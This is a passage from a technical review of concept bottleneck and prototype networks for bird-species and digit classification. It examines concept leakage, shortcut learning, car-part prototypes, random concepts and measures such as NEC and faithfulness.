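Raman and colleagues also prove that correlated concepts make this shortcut possible. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and $s$ of their values serve as clues to one more concept. Each clue occurs in at least a share $\beta$ of the pictures and, when it occurs, indicates the right value with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. A predictor can then reach an error of at most

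$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

without using any direct evidence for the concept. The second term is the chance that no clue occurs, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues that each occur in 40% of the pictures and are right 98% of the time, the error is at most 2.6%. A model trained on CUB has 111 other concepts to draw clues from.

### What the CUB labels can support

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Poeta and colleagues, October 2026) compared the species-level labels with the original labels that crowdworkers gave to each photograph. The two agree on about 82% of photograph-concept pairs, and on 84% when only the workers' most confident answers count. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw something that the species list marks as absent. In the rest, the list includes something that the worker didn't see.

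Many published models match the species labels about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model following the evidence in each photograph would match them only about 82% of the time, so any accuracy well above that must come from recognising the species. Their claim is a little too strong, because some of the disagreements behind the 82% figure are crowdworkers' mistakes, and a model that made fewer mistakes would match the species labels more often. But no model can detect a leg that is hidden in the photograph, so an accuracy of 95% still suggests that the model often infers concepts from the species.

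In another of their results, a CEM looks very much like a lookup table. They rounded its concept scores to 0 or 1 and compared them with the concept lists for all 200 species. On average, the scores differed from the closest list in only 3.9 of the 112 concepts, whereas the crowdworkers' labels for a photograph differ from the list for its species in about 20.

To test how well the concepts alone predict the species, they then trained a linear model, boosted decision trees and a small neural network on the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph. The best reached 37.5% accuracy, while published concept models exceed 70%.

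They treat the 37.5% as the centre of a rough band and stress that it is not a ceiling. The crowdworkers' labels are noisy, and a yes-or-no label discards finer differences in colour and shape that a network could legitimately use. If a model far exceeds this figure, its extra accuracy has to come from something other than the annotated concepts, though the model isn't necessarily ungrounded.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

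In a CEM, some information bypasses the scores. Saralajew and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the species from the concept scores that a user sees, and then from the vectors behind them.

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on the scores | Probe on the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| CEM, photograph labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 68.6% |
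| Joint CBM, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | not tested |
| Joint CBM, photograph labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | not tested |

The probe on the vectors nearly matches or exceeds the CEM's own accuracy, so a linear probe is powerful enough, and the scores contain less information than the vectors. An ordinary CBM passes only its scores to the label predictor, so its gap of 3.6 points with species labels probably comes from differences between the probe and the model's own label predictor. These differences could also explain part of the CEM's gap of 7.2 points, but the CEM's gap of 15.3 points with photograph labels is much harder to explain this way.

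The scores themselves also contain a lot of information about the species. To find out how this information gets there, Saralajew and colleagues trained a series of models that differ in how much of the picture each score can depend on. At each position in the picture, these models compute a vector for every concept and compare it with a learned vector for that concept. The best match across all positions becomes the concept's score. Most of the models were trained only on concept labels. A linear probe then predicted the species from the scores.

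| Area each feature can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 by 33 pixels, trained on species as well | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Most of the drop in species accuracy comes at the first step, from the whole picture to patches of 33 pixels. This means that much of the species information in the scores depends on a wider view of the bird. Some concepts legitimately need that view, because a small patch can't show the shape of a wing or a pattern across the breast. The two columns of accuracy are also closely related, because the concept labels here are species lists, and scores that match the lists less well will also identify the species less well. The smaller patches also required a different backbone,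 so more than the patch size may have changed. For reasons like these, Saralajew and colleagues don't give an exact breakdown of where the accuracy comes from.

The 37.5% that the annotations support comes from photograph labels. When the researchers trained the 33-pixel model on photograph labels too, its scores supported only 25.2%. The 42.8%, which they point out is close to 37.5%, comes from the same model trained on species labels.

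The last row shows the effect of joint training. Rewarding the model for naming the species raised species accuracy from 42.8% to 55.0% but cut concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, while the scores kept the same concept names.

Another source of correlated scores is the way an ordinary CBM computes them. It uses one shared vector $z$ for the whole picture and a weight vector $w_i$ for each concept, so the score before scaling is

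$$s_i=\|w_i\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_i.$$

Only the angle $\theta_i$ measures how well the picture matches the concept. In the CBM that Saralajew and colleagues examined, the lengths of the two vectors accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. A longer $z$ pushes many concept scores to extreme values at once, regardless of what is in the picture. Holding both lengths constant stopped this, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

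### The head in place of the tail

The 33-pixel models show exactly which patch produced a score. Saralajew and colleagues used pictures 224 pixels wide and checked how often that patch was within about 34 pixels of the body part named in the concept.

| Body part in the concept | Trained on species labels | Trained on photograph labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
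| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained on labels assigned by species, the model located most concepts on the head, including those about the wings and tail. The head is often the best clue to a bird's species, and the species determines all the labels. Restricting the model to small patches therefore didn't make it use the right part of the bird. Training on labels for each photograph improved localization for bodies and wings, but it stayed poor for tails and legs, perhaps because they are small and often near the edge of the bird.

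A CEM has no such patches to trace, so Saralajew and colleagues blurred the relevant body part and measured the change in the concept score. The score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.031 when they blurred an unrelated part. But blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user would see a different species next to almost the same concept score.

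The blur could have changed the prediction through other concept scores as well as through the hidden vectors, and this test doesn't separate the two. But it shows that a concept's score is a poor indicator of whether the evidence for that concept is still in the picture.

Blurring had a larger effect on the 33-pixel model. Blurring the relevant part lowered its scores by an average of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.284 for an unrelated part. The effect of blurring the relevant part varied widely, however. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their own concepts by only 0.135.

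### Birds with one feature changed

Blurring only removes evidence. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) provides a sharper test, using generated photographs of familiar species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A model that recognises crown colour should report a yellow crown, while one that recognises the blue jay and infers the crown colour from the species should report a blue one.

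The set contains 38,400 images of 33 species. Bader and colleagues made them with an image generator, discarded images in which another model couldn't find the new attribute, and had people check a sample. They then tested models trained on CUB, using the 17 new attributes that these models have as concepts.

| Model | Concept accuracy on CUB | New attribute reported | Removed attribute still reported |
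|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 96.7% | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Joint CBM | 96.9% | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| CEM | 81.3% | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| Independent CBM, photograph labels | 85.3% | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| People | 82.5% | 94.0% | 3.2% |

The two CBMs with the highest concept accuracy on CUB predicted the missing attribute more often than the visible one. This would happen if the models identified the species and then gave its usual attributes. The use of generated images could make a model less accurate in general, but it doesn't easily explain why the model would predict the missing attribute more often.

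Bader and colleagues emphasise that every CBM predicted the new attribute less than 50% of the time, which they call random chance. That comparison means little, because most concepts are absent from most birds and a sensible model predicts "absent" much more than half the time. One of their models, with a separate network for each concept, predicted the new attribute in 0.4% of cases and the removed one in none, yet its concept accuracy on CUB was 79.4%. A model can evidently get close to 80% by predicting "absent" nearly every time, so the jointly trained 33-pixel model's 70.6% looks very poor.

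The CEM seems to be an exception, since it usually dropped the removed attribute, but its concept accuracy on CUB was also low. In November 2026, *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues) repeated the test with six kinds of model, including a CEM with 96% concept accuracy. This CEM reported the new attribute in 32.6% of cases and the removed one in 47.7%, much like an ordinary CBM. The six models reported the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases.

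Alshami and colleagues also measured how much of a concept's heat map falls on the right part of the bird. On CUB, the share was between 26% and 40% with one way of computing the map and between 53% and 68% with another. Heat maps are still an unreliable way to tell whether the model saw the concept, as Margeloiu and colleagues suspected, and the altered birds are better evidence.

Label-free CBMs rely on picture-and-text models such as CLIP instead of learning from CUB's species lists. Bader and colleagues tested whether six of these models could choose the right attribute from a list. The models chose the new attribute in 39% to 47% of cases and the removed one in 18% to 27%. Random guessing would find the new attribute in 9% of cases, and people found it in 92%. The models therefore did better than a lookup table would, but they were far from reliable.

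An obvious remedy is to label each photograph separately. With these labels, the independent CBM in the table became less likely to report the removed attribute, but no better at finding the new one. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives two reasons why concept labels alone may not be enough. A model can still use one concept to predict another if the two nearly always occur together, and a model trained strictly on noisy labels learns their mistakes.

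*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) builds the blurring test into training. Its model, EA-CBM, learns from pictures in which the relevant regions are marked. Training encourages a concept score to fall more when the software removes the marked region than when it removes a control region. This addresses the problem directly, but it requires someone to mark the regions.

### Three causal questions

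"The bird has a curved beak, so the model predicted a curlew" sounds like a causal explanation. It could answer any of three questions:

- What in the picture caused the score? To find out, someone has to change the picture from $x$ to $x'$, for example by altering the beak, and compare the scores $g_j(x)$ and $g_j(x')$.
- How does the label predictor use the score? To find out, someone has to replace the score $\hat c_j$ with another value $v$ and recompute the label $f(\hat c)$.
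- What would happen in the world if the concept changed? This is a question about $P(Y\mid do(C_j=v))$, the probability of each label if somebody set the real concept to $v$. It can differ from the probability among cases where the concept merely happens to be $v$.

Tests with blurred images and altered birds help show whether the model saw the concept in the picture. Intervening on a concept score only shows how the label predictor uses that score.

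Suppose a model uses a "curved beak" score to tell a curved-beaked species from a straight-beaked one, but the score comes from the plumage. A bird of the curved-beaked species has lost the end of its beak, so the rest is straight. The model still scores "curved beak" at 0.95 and names the right species. When a careful user sees the straight beak and corrects the score to 0, the model switches to the wrong species.

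This intervention shows that the label predictor depends heavily on the score. It doesn't show that the score came from the beak, because the label would have changed in the same way if the score had come from there. It also doesn't show the effect of changing a real beak, since breaking a bird's beak doesn't change its species.

Saralajew and colleagues make a similar argument about correcting concept scores. If the score for a beak tracks the species, the label predictor learns to treat it as evidence of the species. A user who looks at the beak and corrects the score is describing the beak, but the predictor still treats the number as evidence of the species. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections, so it is unclear how often this does harm in practice.

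The usual experiments on CUB are unlikely to reveal the problem because they copy in the species labels, so each "correction" gives the model information about the species. Judging by the crowdworkers, a birdwatcher who reports what is visible in the photograph would enter something else for almost one concept in five.

### Concepts arranged by cause and effect

A standard CBM connects every concept directly to the label. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can lead readers to false conclusions. If a model predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough", a reader may think that treating the cough would reduce the risk of cancer.

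Their model, C²BM, arranges the concepts and the label in a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. It predicts each variable $V_i$ from its direct causes, which they call its parents:

$$V_i=\sum_{V_j\in \mathrm{PA}_i}\theta_{ij}(x)\,V_j.$$

Here $\mathrm{PA}_i$ is the set of parents, and a small neural network computes the weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$ separately for each input $x$. If a user corrects a concept, the correction also changes the concept's effects but not its causes.

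The graph can come from experts, but De Felice and colleagues also build it automatically. A standard algorithm first looks for dependencies in the data. Data alone often can't determine which way an arrow should point, so De Felice and colleagues then use a language model with access to relevant documents to set the direction of the uncertain arrows or remove them. They ask it each question ten times and take the most common answer.

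They tested this on artificial data from well-known causal networks, whose true graphs are available. For a network of proteins in cells with 17 arrows, using the data alone led to 17 errors, and adding the language model reduced them to 7. For a weather network with 66 arrows, there were 22 errors with or without the language model. These networks are published, so the model's training data may have included some of them, and an unfamiliar subject could be harder.

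In one experiment, the graph corrected how C²BM used its concepts but not how it recognised them. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones. All the odd digits were green in the training pictures, while all the even digits were green in the test pictures. C²BM failed on the test pictures, like every other model, because its encoder had learned to rely on colour. But the language model had removed the arrow between colour and oddness from the graph, so when the researchers supplied the correct digit, C²BM was right about 90% of the time, a much larger improvement than for the other models.

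Another experiment used photographs of faces and an invented hiring rule, in which a biased manager considers attractive applicants "qualified" and being qualified leads to being hired. When the researchers fixed "qualified" at a chosen value, changing "attractive" had no effect on C²BM's hiring decision, while in a standard linear CBM the effect was 21.9%. C²BM's design guarantees this result, because its only path from "attractive" to the decision runs through "qualified".

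The result is also narrower than it may seem, because the weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$ depend on the photograph, so an applicant's appearance can still influence the decision without passing through the concept "attractive". The weights can clearly carry information that the concepts leave out. When De Felice and colleagues removed some concepts from a medical dataset, the accuracy of a linear CBM fell from 71.2% to 56.0%, but C²BM's fell only from 71.4% to 70.8%.

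C²BM can answer questions about the world only if its graph is correct and includes the important common causes, and its encoder still works when conditions change. If the graph were wrong, the model would give equally clear answers about causes that don't exist. De Felice and colleagues leave hidden common causes to future work and do not claim to recover the true equations that connect the variables.

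### How many wrong concepts fit the labels?

C²BM assumes that each concept matches its name. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines when training can ensure this. It mostly considers models that learn concepts without concept labels, which is a harder setting than CUB.

In Bortolotti and colleagues' main example, a model is given two handwritten digits and must predict whether their sum is odd. The intended concepts are the digits. But the model could instead classify every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, because this never changes whether the sum is odd. Its labels would all be correct even though most of its concepts would be wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues call such a solution a reasoning shortcut.

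They count 64 such shortcuts for digits from 0 to 4 if the designer fixes the rule that turns concepts into labels. If the model also learns the rule, there are about 100,000, because a wrong rule can then compensate for wrong concepts. A typical CBM learns its label predictor, so it belongs to the second case.

They prove that if the task allows no shortcuts of this kind, a model with perfect predictions must have learned the intended concepts and rule, although the concepts may be named or ordered differently. The proof assumes that the input determines the true concepts, that the true concepts determine the label, and that the label predictor does not become more confident when it is unsure which of two sets of concepts is present.

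The experiments fit the theory. When the task was to give the sum, which allows no shortcuts, a CBM trained without concept labels recovered the digits with an F1 score of 0.99 (F1 measures accuracy, and 1 is perfect). When the task was only to say whether the sum was odd, the same kind of model scored 0.90 for its answers but 0.09 for its concepts. Several common remedies, such as requiring the model to reconstruct the picture from its concepts, did not improve the concepts.

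Correct concepts are not always enough for a correct prediction either. In another experiment, the training pairs were even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, and the test pairs were even-odd. A model can handle all the training pairs by coding odd as 1 and even as 0, then subtracting the second digit's code from the first's. This gives 1 for odd-even and 0 for the other two. For even-odd it gives −1, a value that did not occur in training.

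| What the training supplied besides the labels | F1 on familiar kinds of pair | F1 on even-odd pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The correct rule, taught on true digits | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The true digits in every picture | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A model trained with the true digits for every picture still got most of the new pairs wrong, because its label predictor had learned a rule that only worked for the pairs in the training data. The same problem arises with bird photographs, since the CUB training data contains no blue jays with yellow crowns.

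CUB also violates the proof's first requirement, that the input must determine the true concepts, because no network can recover the colour of a leg that the photograph doesn't show.

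## Can irrelevant prototypes or concepts replace the real ones without loss of accuracy?

A model can classify well from concept scores that rest on the wrong evidence, and often even from concepts or prototypes that have nothing to do with the task.

A prototype network describes a patch by its similarities to stored vectors. These similarities fix the patch's position in latent space, much as exact distances to three landmarks fix a position on a flat map, provided the landmarks aren't in a straight line. The landmarks can be churches or petrol stations. Similarly, training can fit the last layer to the patch's position, whatever the stored vectors depict.

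Let $z$ be a latent vector of $d$ numbers, and let $p$ and $q$ be two reference vectors. Then

$$\|z-p\|^2-\|z-q\|^2=2\,z\cdot(q-p)+\|p\|^2-\|q\|^2.$$

The squared length of $z$ cancels out, so this difference is a linear function of $z$. With $d+1$ references that don't all lie in one plane (or its higher-dimensional equivalent), weighted sums of squared distances can reproduce every linear function of $z$, including the one an ordinary network's last layer computes, apart from a constant that the last layer can add. The result doesn't carry over exactly to ProtoPNet, which takes logarithms and keeps only the best match among 49 cells. But ProtoPNet has 2,000 references, far more than $d+1$, because its latent vectors contain only a few hundred numbers.

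García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, use the same geometry to run a network backwards. Their algorithm, which borrows from satellite positioning, finds the latent point with a given list of distances to prototypes.

High accuracy therefore shows only that the references, taken together, locate the input well enough. It doesn't show that any of them means something.

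### Bird species explained by car parts

In *Birds look like cars*, Hubert Baniecki and Przemysław Biecek tested this on ProtoViT, a prototype network with a vision transformer backbone. They trained it on CUB as usual, then replaced each stored prototype with the most similar vector they could find among patches of car photographs and refitted the last layer. They repeated the experiment with 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species that aren't in CUB.

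| Backbone | Prototypes from CUB birds | From unfamiliar birds | From cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the CaiT backbone, the car version comes within 0.1 percentage points of the accuracy that Ma and colleagues originally reported for ProtoViT, so a reader who checked only the accuracy would not notice the substitution. In a cruder version, Baniecki and Biecek randomly assigned the car pictures to the 200 bird species and chose each prototype's replacement only from the pictures assigned to its species. Accuracy then fell to between 68.6% and 77.1%, still far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing.

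The resulting explanations are absurd. In one, the model correctly identifies a least auklet, a small seabird, and the largest contribution comes from the similarity between the bird's eye and a headlight. The model scores that similarity at 3.23 out of 4.

The car patches may not be entirely irrelevant. They were the nearest ones available in latent space, and some pairs share an obvious feature, such as blue plumage and blue paint, or a black wing and a black door. Perhaps the original prototype never represented a wing, only a large black area, which a car door illustrates just as well. This would fit the finding by Schlinge and colleagues that ProtoPNet's latent vectors encode general shape and colour more than distinct body parts. If so, the original explanation was already misleading, because it suggested that the network was detecting a body part when it was detecting a colour.

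Baniecki and Biecek doubt even this interpretation. People shown two patches side by side look for a resemblance and usually find one, but it may not be the one the network used. One prototype matched birds' bellies to headlights, which is harder to explain by colour.

The unfamiliar birds are more worrying than the cars. Anyone who looks at the explanation can see a car, but a patch of the wrong bird looks normal, and only someone who knows birds well would notice that the species isn't in the dataset. Checking that each picture produces the stored vector beside it wouldn't help either, because the substituted patches do produce those vectors.

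Someone who controls the training can also tamper with a prototype network so that a changed prediction comes with a normal-looking explanation.

### A picture of a 0 that counts as a 1

A prototype's picture can also fail to match its role in the last layer. García-Cuesta and colleagues studied networks that classify handwritten digits by comparing whole digits, rather than patches, with prototypes. A decoder turns each prototype back into a picture for the user. They report that in a two-class task, such a network can classify accurately and show pictures that look like a 0 while its internal mechanism aligns more closely with 1. They conclude that prototypes can lose their meaning, by design or by accident, while the explanation still looks convincing.

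Their training objective allows this. It rewards correct labels, accurate reconstruction of the pictures, and prototypes that lie close to real examples, but no term requires a prototype that looks like a 0 to count in favour of 0.

Suppose two prototypes both look like a 0 and always have nearly the same similarity $s$ to the input. If their weights for the class "0" are +3 and −2, together they add about $s$ to that class's score, as a single prototype with a weight of +1 would. The prediction is still right, but one prototype that looks like a 0 counts as evidence against the class "0". Baniecki and Biecek found such contradictory weights in their car model, among the closest prototypes for the pine grosbeak. ProtoPNet makes these contradictions less likely because its training starts with a positive weight between each prototype and its own class.

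### How far the prototype results reach

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable", a broader claim than their experiment supports. The experiment shows that ProtoViT's design doesn't guarantee meaningful prototypes, but a particular model's prototypes could still be good. Replacing the prototypes also requires full access to the model. Baniecki and Biecek tried this only on ProtoViT and only with birds, though they expect it to work elsewhere.

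Some designs, such as PIP-Net, have no stored prototype vectors to swap. PIP-Net never copies training patches into the model. Its prototypes are outputs of the backbone, and the software finds pictures to illustrate them afterwards. Those pictures still need to illustrate the prototypes well.

Concepts with human labels are also harder to swap. Training penalises a CBM whenever its "red wing" score disagrees with the annotations, so turning that score into a headlight detector would require different annotations. Baniecki and Biecek therefore suggest using CBMs where security matters, and add that any shortcut such a model learns will at least correspond to a named concept.

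However, this protection comes from human labels. Label-free CBMs have none, so a researcher can replace every concept with a random word and measure the change in accuracy.

### How many random concepts are enough?

Mahinpei and colleagues had already classified digits from meaningless concepts defined by random hyperplanes. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general result. Suppose an ordinary last layer computes $f(z)=w\cdot z+b$ from a latent vector $z$ of $d$ numbers. Now put a concept layer in front of it that computes $k$ scores, each a weighted sum of the numbers in $z$ with weights drawn at random. If a new linear layer imitates $f$ as well as it can from these scores, its average squared error $E(k)$ satisfies

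$$E(k)\le\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\|w\|^2\quad\text{for } k<d,\qquad E(k)=0\quad\text{for } k\ge d.$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the latent vectors in any direction. The limit falls linearly as $k$ grows. With $d=512$, 256 random concepts halve it and 512 reduce it to zero.

The factor $1-k/d$ arises because the $k$ random directions span a random $k$-dimensional subspace of the latent space, and the new layer can reproduce only the part of $w$ that lies in it. On average, that part accounts for $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$, leaving $1-k/d$ that the layer cannot reproduce. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the subspace is the whole latent space, and the new layer can undo the random concept layer completely.

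In practice, far fewer concepts can be enough. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) used random dictionary phrases as concepts for CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten kinds of object. They scored each picture on a phrase by the similarity between the two in CLIP's latent space, where vectors have 512 numbers. With only 64 phrases, accuracy reached 90%, compared with about 94.6% for a classifier that used the latent vectors directly. With that many phrases, the theorem's limit has fallen by only an eighth. CLIP's phrase vectors aren't random in the theorem's sense, but they are just as irrelevant to the task. A classifier can also be accurate despite a good deal of squared error, because its answer is right as long as the correct class has the highest total.

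Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, give another reason. Latent vectors don't fill their space evenly and seem to lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. In the simplest case, every latent vector has the form $a=Uy$, where $y$ contains only $m$ numbers. A random concept layer $P$ then produces the scores $c=PUy$. If there are at least $m$ scores, these equations almost certainly have a single solution, and

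$$a=U(PU)^{+}c$$

recovers the original vector exactly. The matrix $(PU)^{+}$, called the pseudoinverse, undoes the multiplication by $PU$. A last layer that includes this step makes the same predictions as the network without concepts. For a curved surface, the number of random concepts needed grows in proportion to $m$ but only with the logarithm of $d$, though the last layer may then have to be nonlinear.

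Post-hoc CBMs add a concept layer to a network that is already trained. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested them on four datasets, including CUB. They compared concept layers built from annotated pictures, a knowledge graph or a language model's suggestions with random layers of the same size. The models with real concepts were only marginally more accurate.

### Counting effective concepts

Random concepts work because the last layer can combine hundreds of them. The remedy that Srivastava and colleagues propose is to limit how many it may combine. Their measure, the number of effective concepts or NEC, is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

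$$\mathrm{NEC}=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\{w_{ij}\neq0\},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $i$. They suggest comparing models at an NEC of 5, so that a user can inspect every concept behind a class. The table shows accuracy at that level for an untrained random layer, a label-free CBM and their own model, VLG-CBM.

| Dataset and backbone | Random layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
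|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

Limiting NEC clearly lowers accuracy with random concepts, as it should. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy is close to the best possible when NEC is large but falls to 67.6% when NEC is five.

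The last row is less reassuring, because random concepts on CUB with a ResNet-18 reach 68.9% and beat the label-free CBM by more than 15 points. This backbone had probably already learned to separate the species, so almost any direction in its latent space carries some information about them. Training can also select any five of the 512 concepts for each species, which allows about 290 billion combinations.

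A low NEC also helps ensure that the contributions shown to users determine the prediction. Many CBMs show only the five largest contributions even though their last layers are dense. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class, the predictions on CUB changed in 49.2% of cases for the label-free CBM, 81.4% and 98.3% for two other models, and 0.12% for VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5. In the first three models, the five largest weights often don't determine the label, much as a short list of prototypes may not.

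### "Bird pizza"

Using only a few concepts offers no protection if the concept labels reveal the class. In VLG-CBM, a language model first proposes visual features for each class. Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text descriptions, then searches the training pictures for those features, and its detections become the concept labels.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, replaced each of these features with "bird" and a random English word, such as "bird pizza", and changed nothing else. On CUB, the model did just as well with the random phrases as with the real ones. It still came close to the ordinary network's 76.7% accuracy and needed only one or two concepts per prediction.

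The order of the steps caused this, because Grounding DINO looks for a species' concepts only in pictures of that species. If "bird pizza" is on the list for the cardinal, the detector may report it in some pictures of cardinals, but never in pictures of anything else. The label "bird pizza: present" therefore implies "cardinal", and a concept layer that learns to predict the label has largely learned to recognise cardinals. This probably also contributed to the high accuracies in the last column of the table above.

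The fix is to search for every concept in every picture. When De Santis and colleagues did this, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random concepts, and the real ones did slightly better than the random ones when few concepts were allowed. They estimate that the search would take about 300 days on one graphics processor for ImageNet.

With about five concepts per prediction, the corrected model names the right species 69.1% of the time, but its concept scores agree poorly with the detector's labels on test pictures. Their average AUC is 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. Some of this disagreement must be due to the detector's own mistakes. Even so, the scores must be carrying information beyond their named concepts, since they can distinguish 200 species this well while matching those concepts so weakly.

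With three classes, an NEC of 5 limits the entire model to 15 concepts, but a varied class may need many concepts to cover all its forms. De Santis and colleagues therefore propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which is measured for individual predictions. They multiply each concept score by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest products are needed to reach 95% of the total. A model can then have a large vocabulary and still use only a few concepts to explain each prediction.

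De Santis and colleagues' own model, M-CBM, starts from what an ordinary network has already learned, using a sparse autoencoder to split the network's latent vectors into recurring components. GPT-4.1, a language model that can read pictures, names each component from examples. It then labels up to about 1,000 pictures per concept without being given their classes. On CUB, M-CBM reaches 73.7% accuracy with about five contributing concepts, and its concept scores have an AUC of 0.90 against GPT-4.1's labels. The real names clearly beat random phrases between three and five concepts, but the random phrases do about as well from about ten concepts upwards. De Santis and colleagues say that counting concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

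### When the last layer hides a bad concept layer

If the last layer can compensate for meaningless concepts, it can also compensate for concepts that a model has simply learned badly. Schmalwasser and colleagues examined this by looking at the concept layer separately. They call a concept layer $\pi_\theta$ faithful if its parameters $\theta$ minimise the average error

$$\mathbb E_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[\mathcal L(\pi_\theta(f(x)),\,c)\big].$$

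Here $f$ is the backbone, $x$ is a picture, $c$ contains its true concepts, and $\mathcal L$ measures how far the scores are from $c$. The important part is $P_{\text{task}}$, which requires the pictures to come from the task the model will perform. This use of "faithful" is unusual because it refers to whether the concepts are right, not whether the prediction depended on them.

The definition also differs from that of leakage. In one of their models, every concept score was right, but the last layer still used extra information in the scores. In others, the concepts were wrong, even though the last layer used them exactly as their names would suggest.

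The experiment used artificial pictures of shapes with known colours and textures. The task was to name one of 36 combinations, such as "red striped square". One version used the usual last layer, which learns from the model's own scores, and another used a fixed rule that would be optimal if the concepts were correct.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right | Label right, learned last layer | Label right, fixed rule |
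|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task pictures, a quarter of the labels wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task pictures labelled by CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task pictures labelled by DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
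| Task pictures labelled by Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

With the fixed rule, the eight models' accuracy ranges from 100% down to 4%, which is hardly better than guessing (2.8%), although all eight appear to work based on the third column.

The second column is also misleading, because the model trained on Grounding DINO's labels gets 85% of its concepts right but is useless with the fixed rule. Schmalwasser and colleagues note that the detector, which learned from natural photographs, struggled to find these concepts in drawings on a white background. A model trained on such labels can get most concepts right by nearly always predicting "absent", as one that Bader and colleagues tested did, but this gives the fixed rule almost no information.

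They also compared the direction of each concept in latent space with the correct direction. This measure was close to zero on task pictures for all four models with imperfect labels, including the one that got 98% of its concepts right, so it is a poor indicator of whether such a model recognises its concepts.

#### Concepts learned from other pictures

Annotated pictures are rarely available for a new task, so designers often train the concept layer on a different collection. "Striped" may then look different in the two places. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt an inequality from research on moving models between datasets:

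$$J_{\text{task}}\le J_{\text{aux}}+\tfrac12\hat d+\Omega+\lambda.$$

$J_{\text{task}}$ and $J_{\text{aux}}$ are the concept errors on the task's pictures and on the other collection, $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of samples, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single concept layer can achieve on both. $\lambda$ is treated as negligible, which assumes that each concept means the same in both collections.

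The term $\hat d$ measures how different the collections are. It is estimated by training a classifier to tell from the latent vectors which collection a picture came from. If the classifier's error rate is $\varepsilon$, then $\hat d\approx2(1-2\varepsilon)$. The estimate ranges from 0, when the classifier can't tell the collections apart and is wrong half the time, to 2, when it makes no errors.

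The inequality is a weak guarantee because $\frac12\hat d$ is 1 for separable collections, which permits an error of 100%. The estimate works better as a warning sign. Its correlation with the actual rise in concept error was above 0.9 on the artificial pictures and above 0.85 between CUB and Broden, a collection of pictures with annotated concepts. It also needs no concept labels for the new task.

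#### Labels from another model

The alternative is to let a model such as CLIP label the task's own pictures. Errors then matter most when they follow a pattern. For concept $k$, let $\tilde c_k$ be the supplied label, $c_k^*$ the true one, and $f_j$ any of the backbone's latent numbers. For the usual linear concept layers, Schmalwasser and colleagues show that training still finds the best layer if

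$$\mathbb E\big[(\tilde c_k(x)-c_k^*(x))\,f_j(x)\big]=0\qquad\text{for every } j.$$

Random labelling errors can roughly cancel out, but if a labeller marks a boat as present whenever an image contains water, the model learns to detect water.

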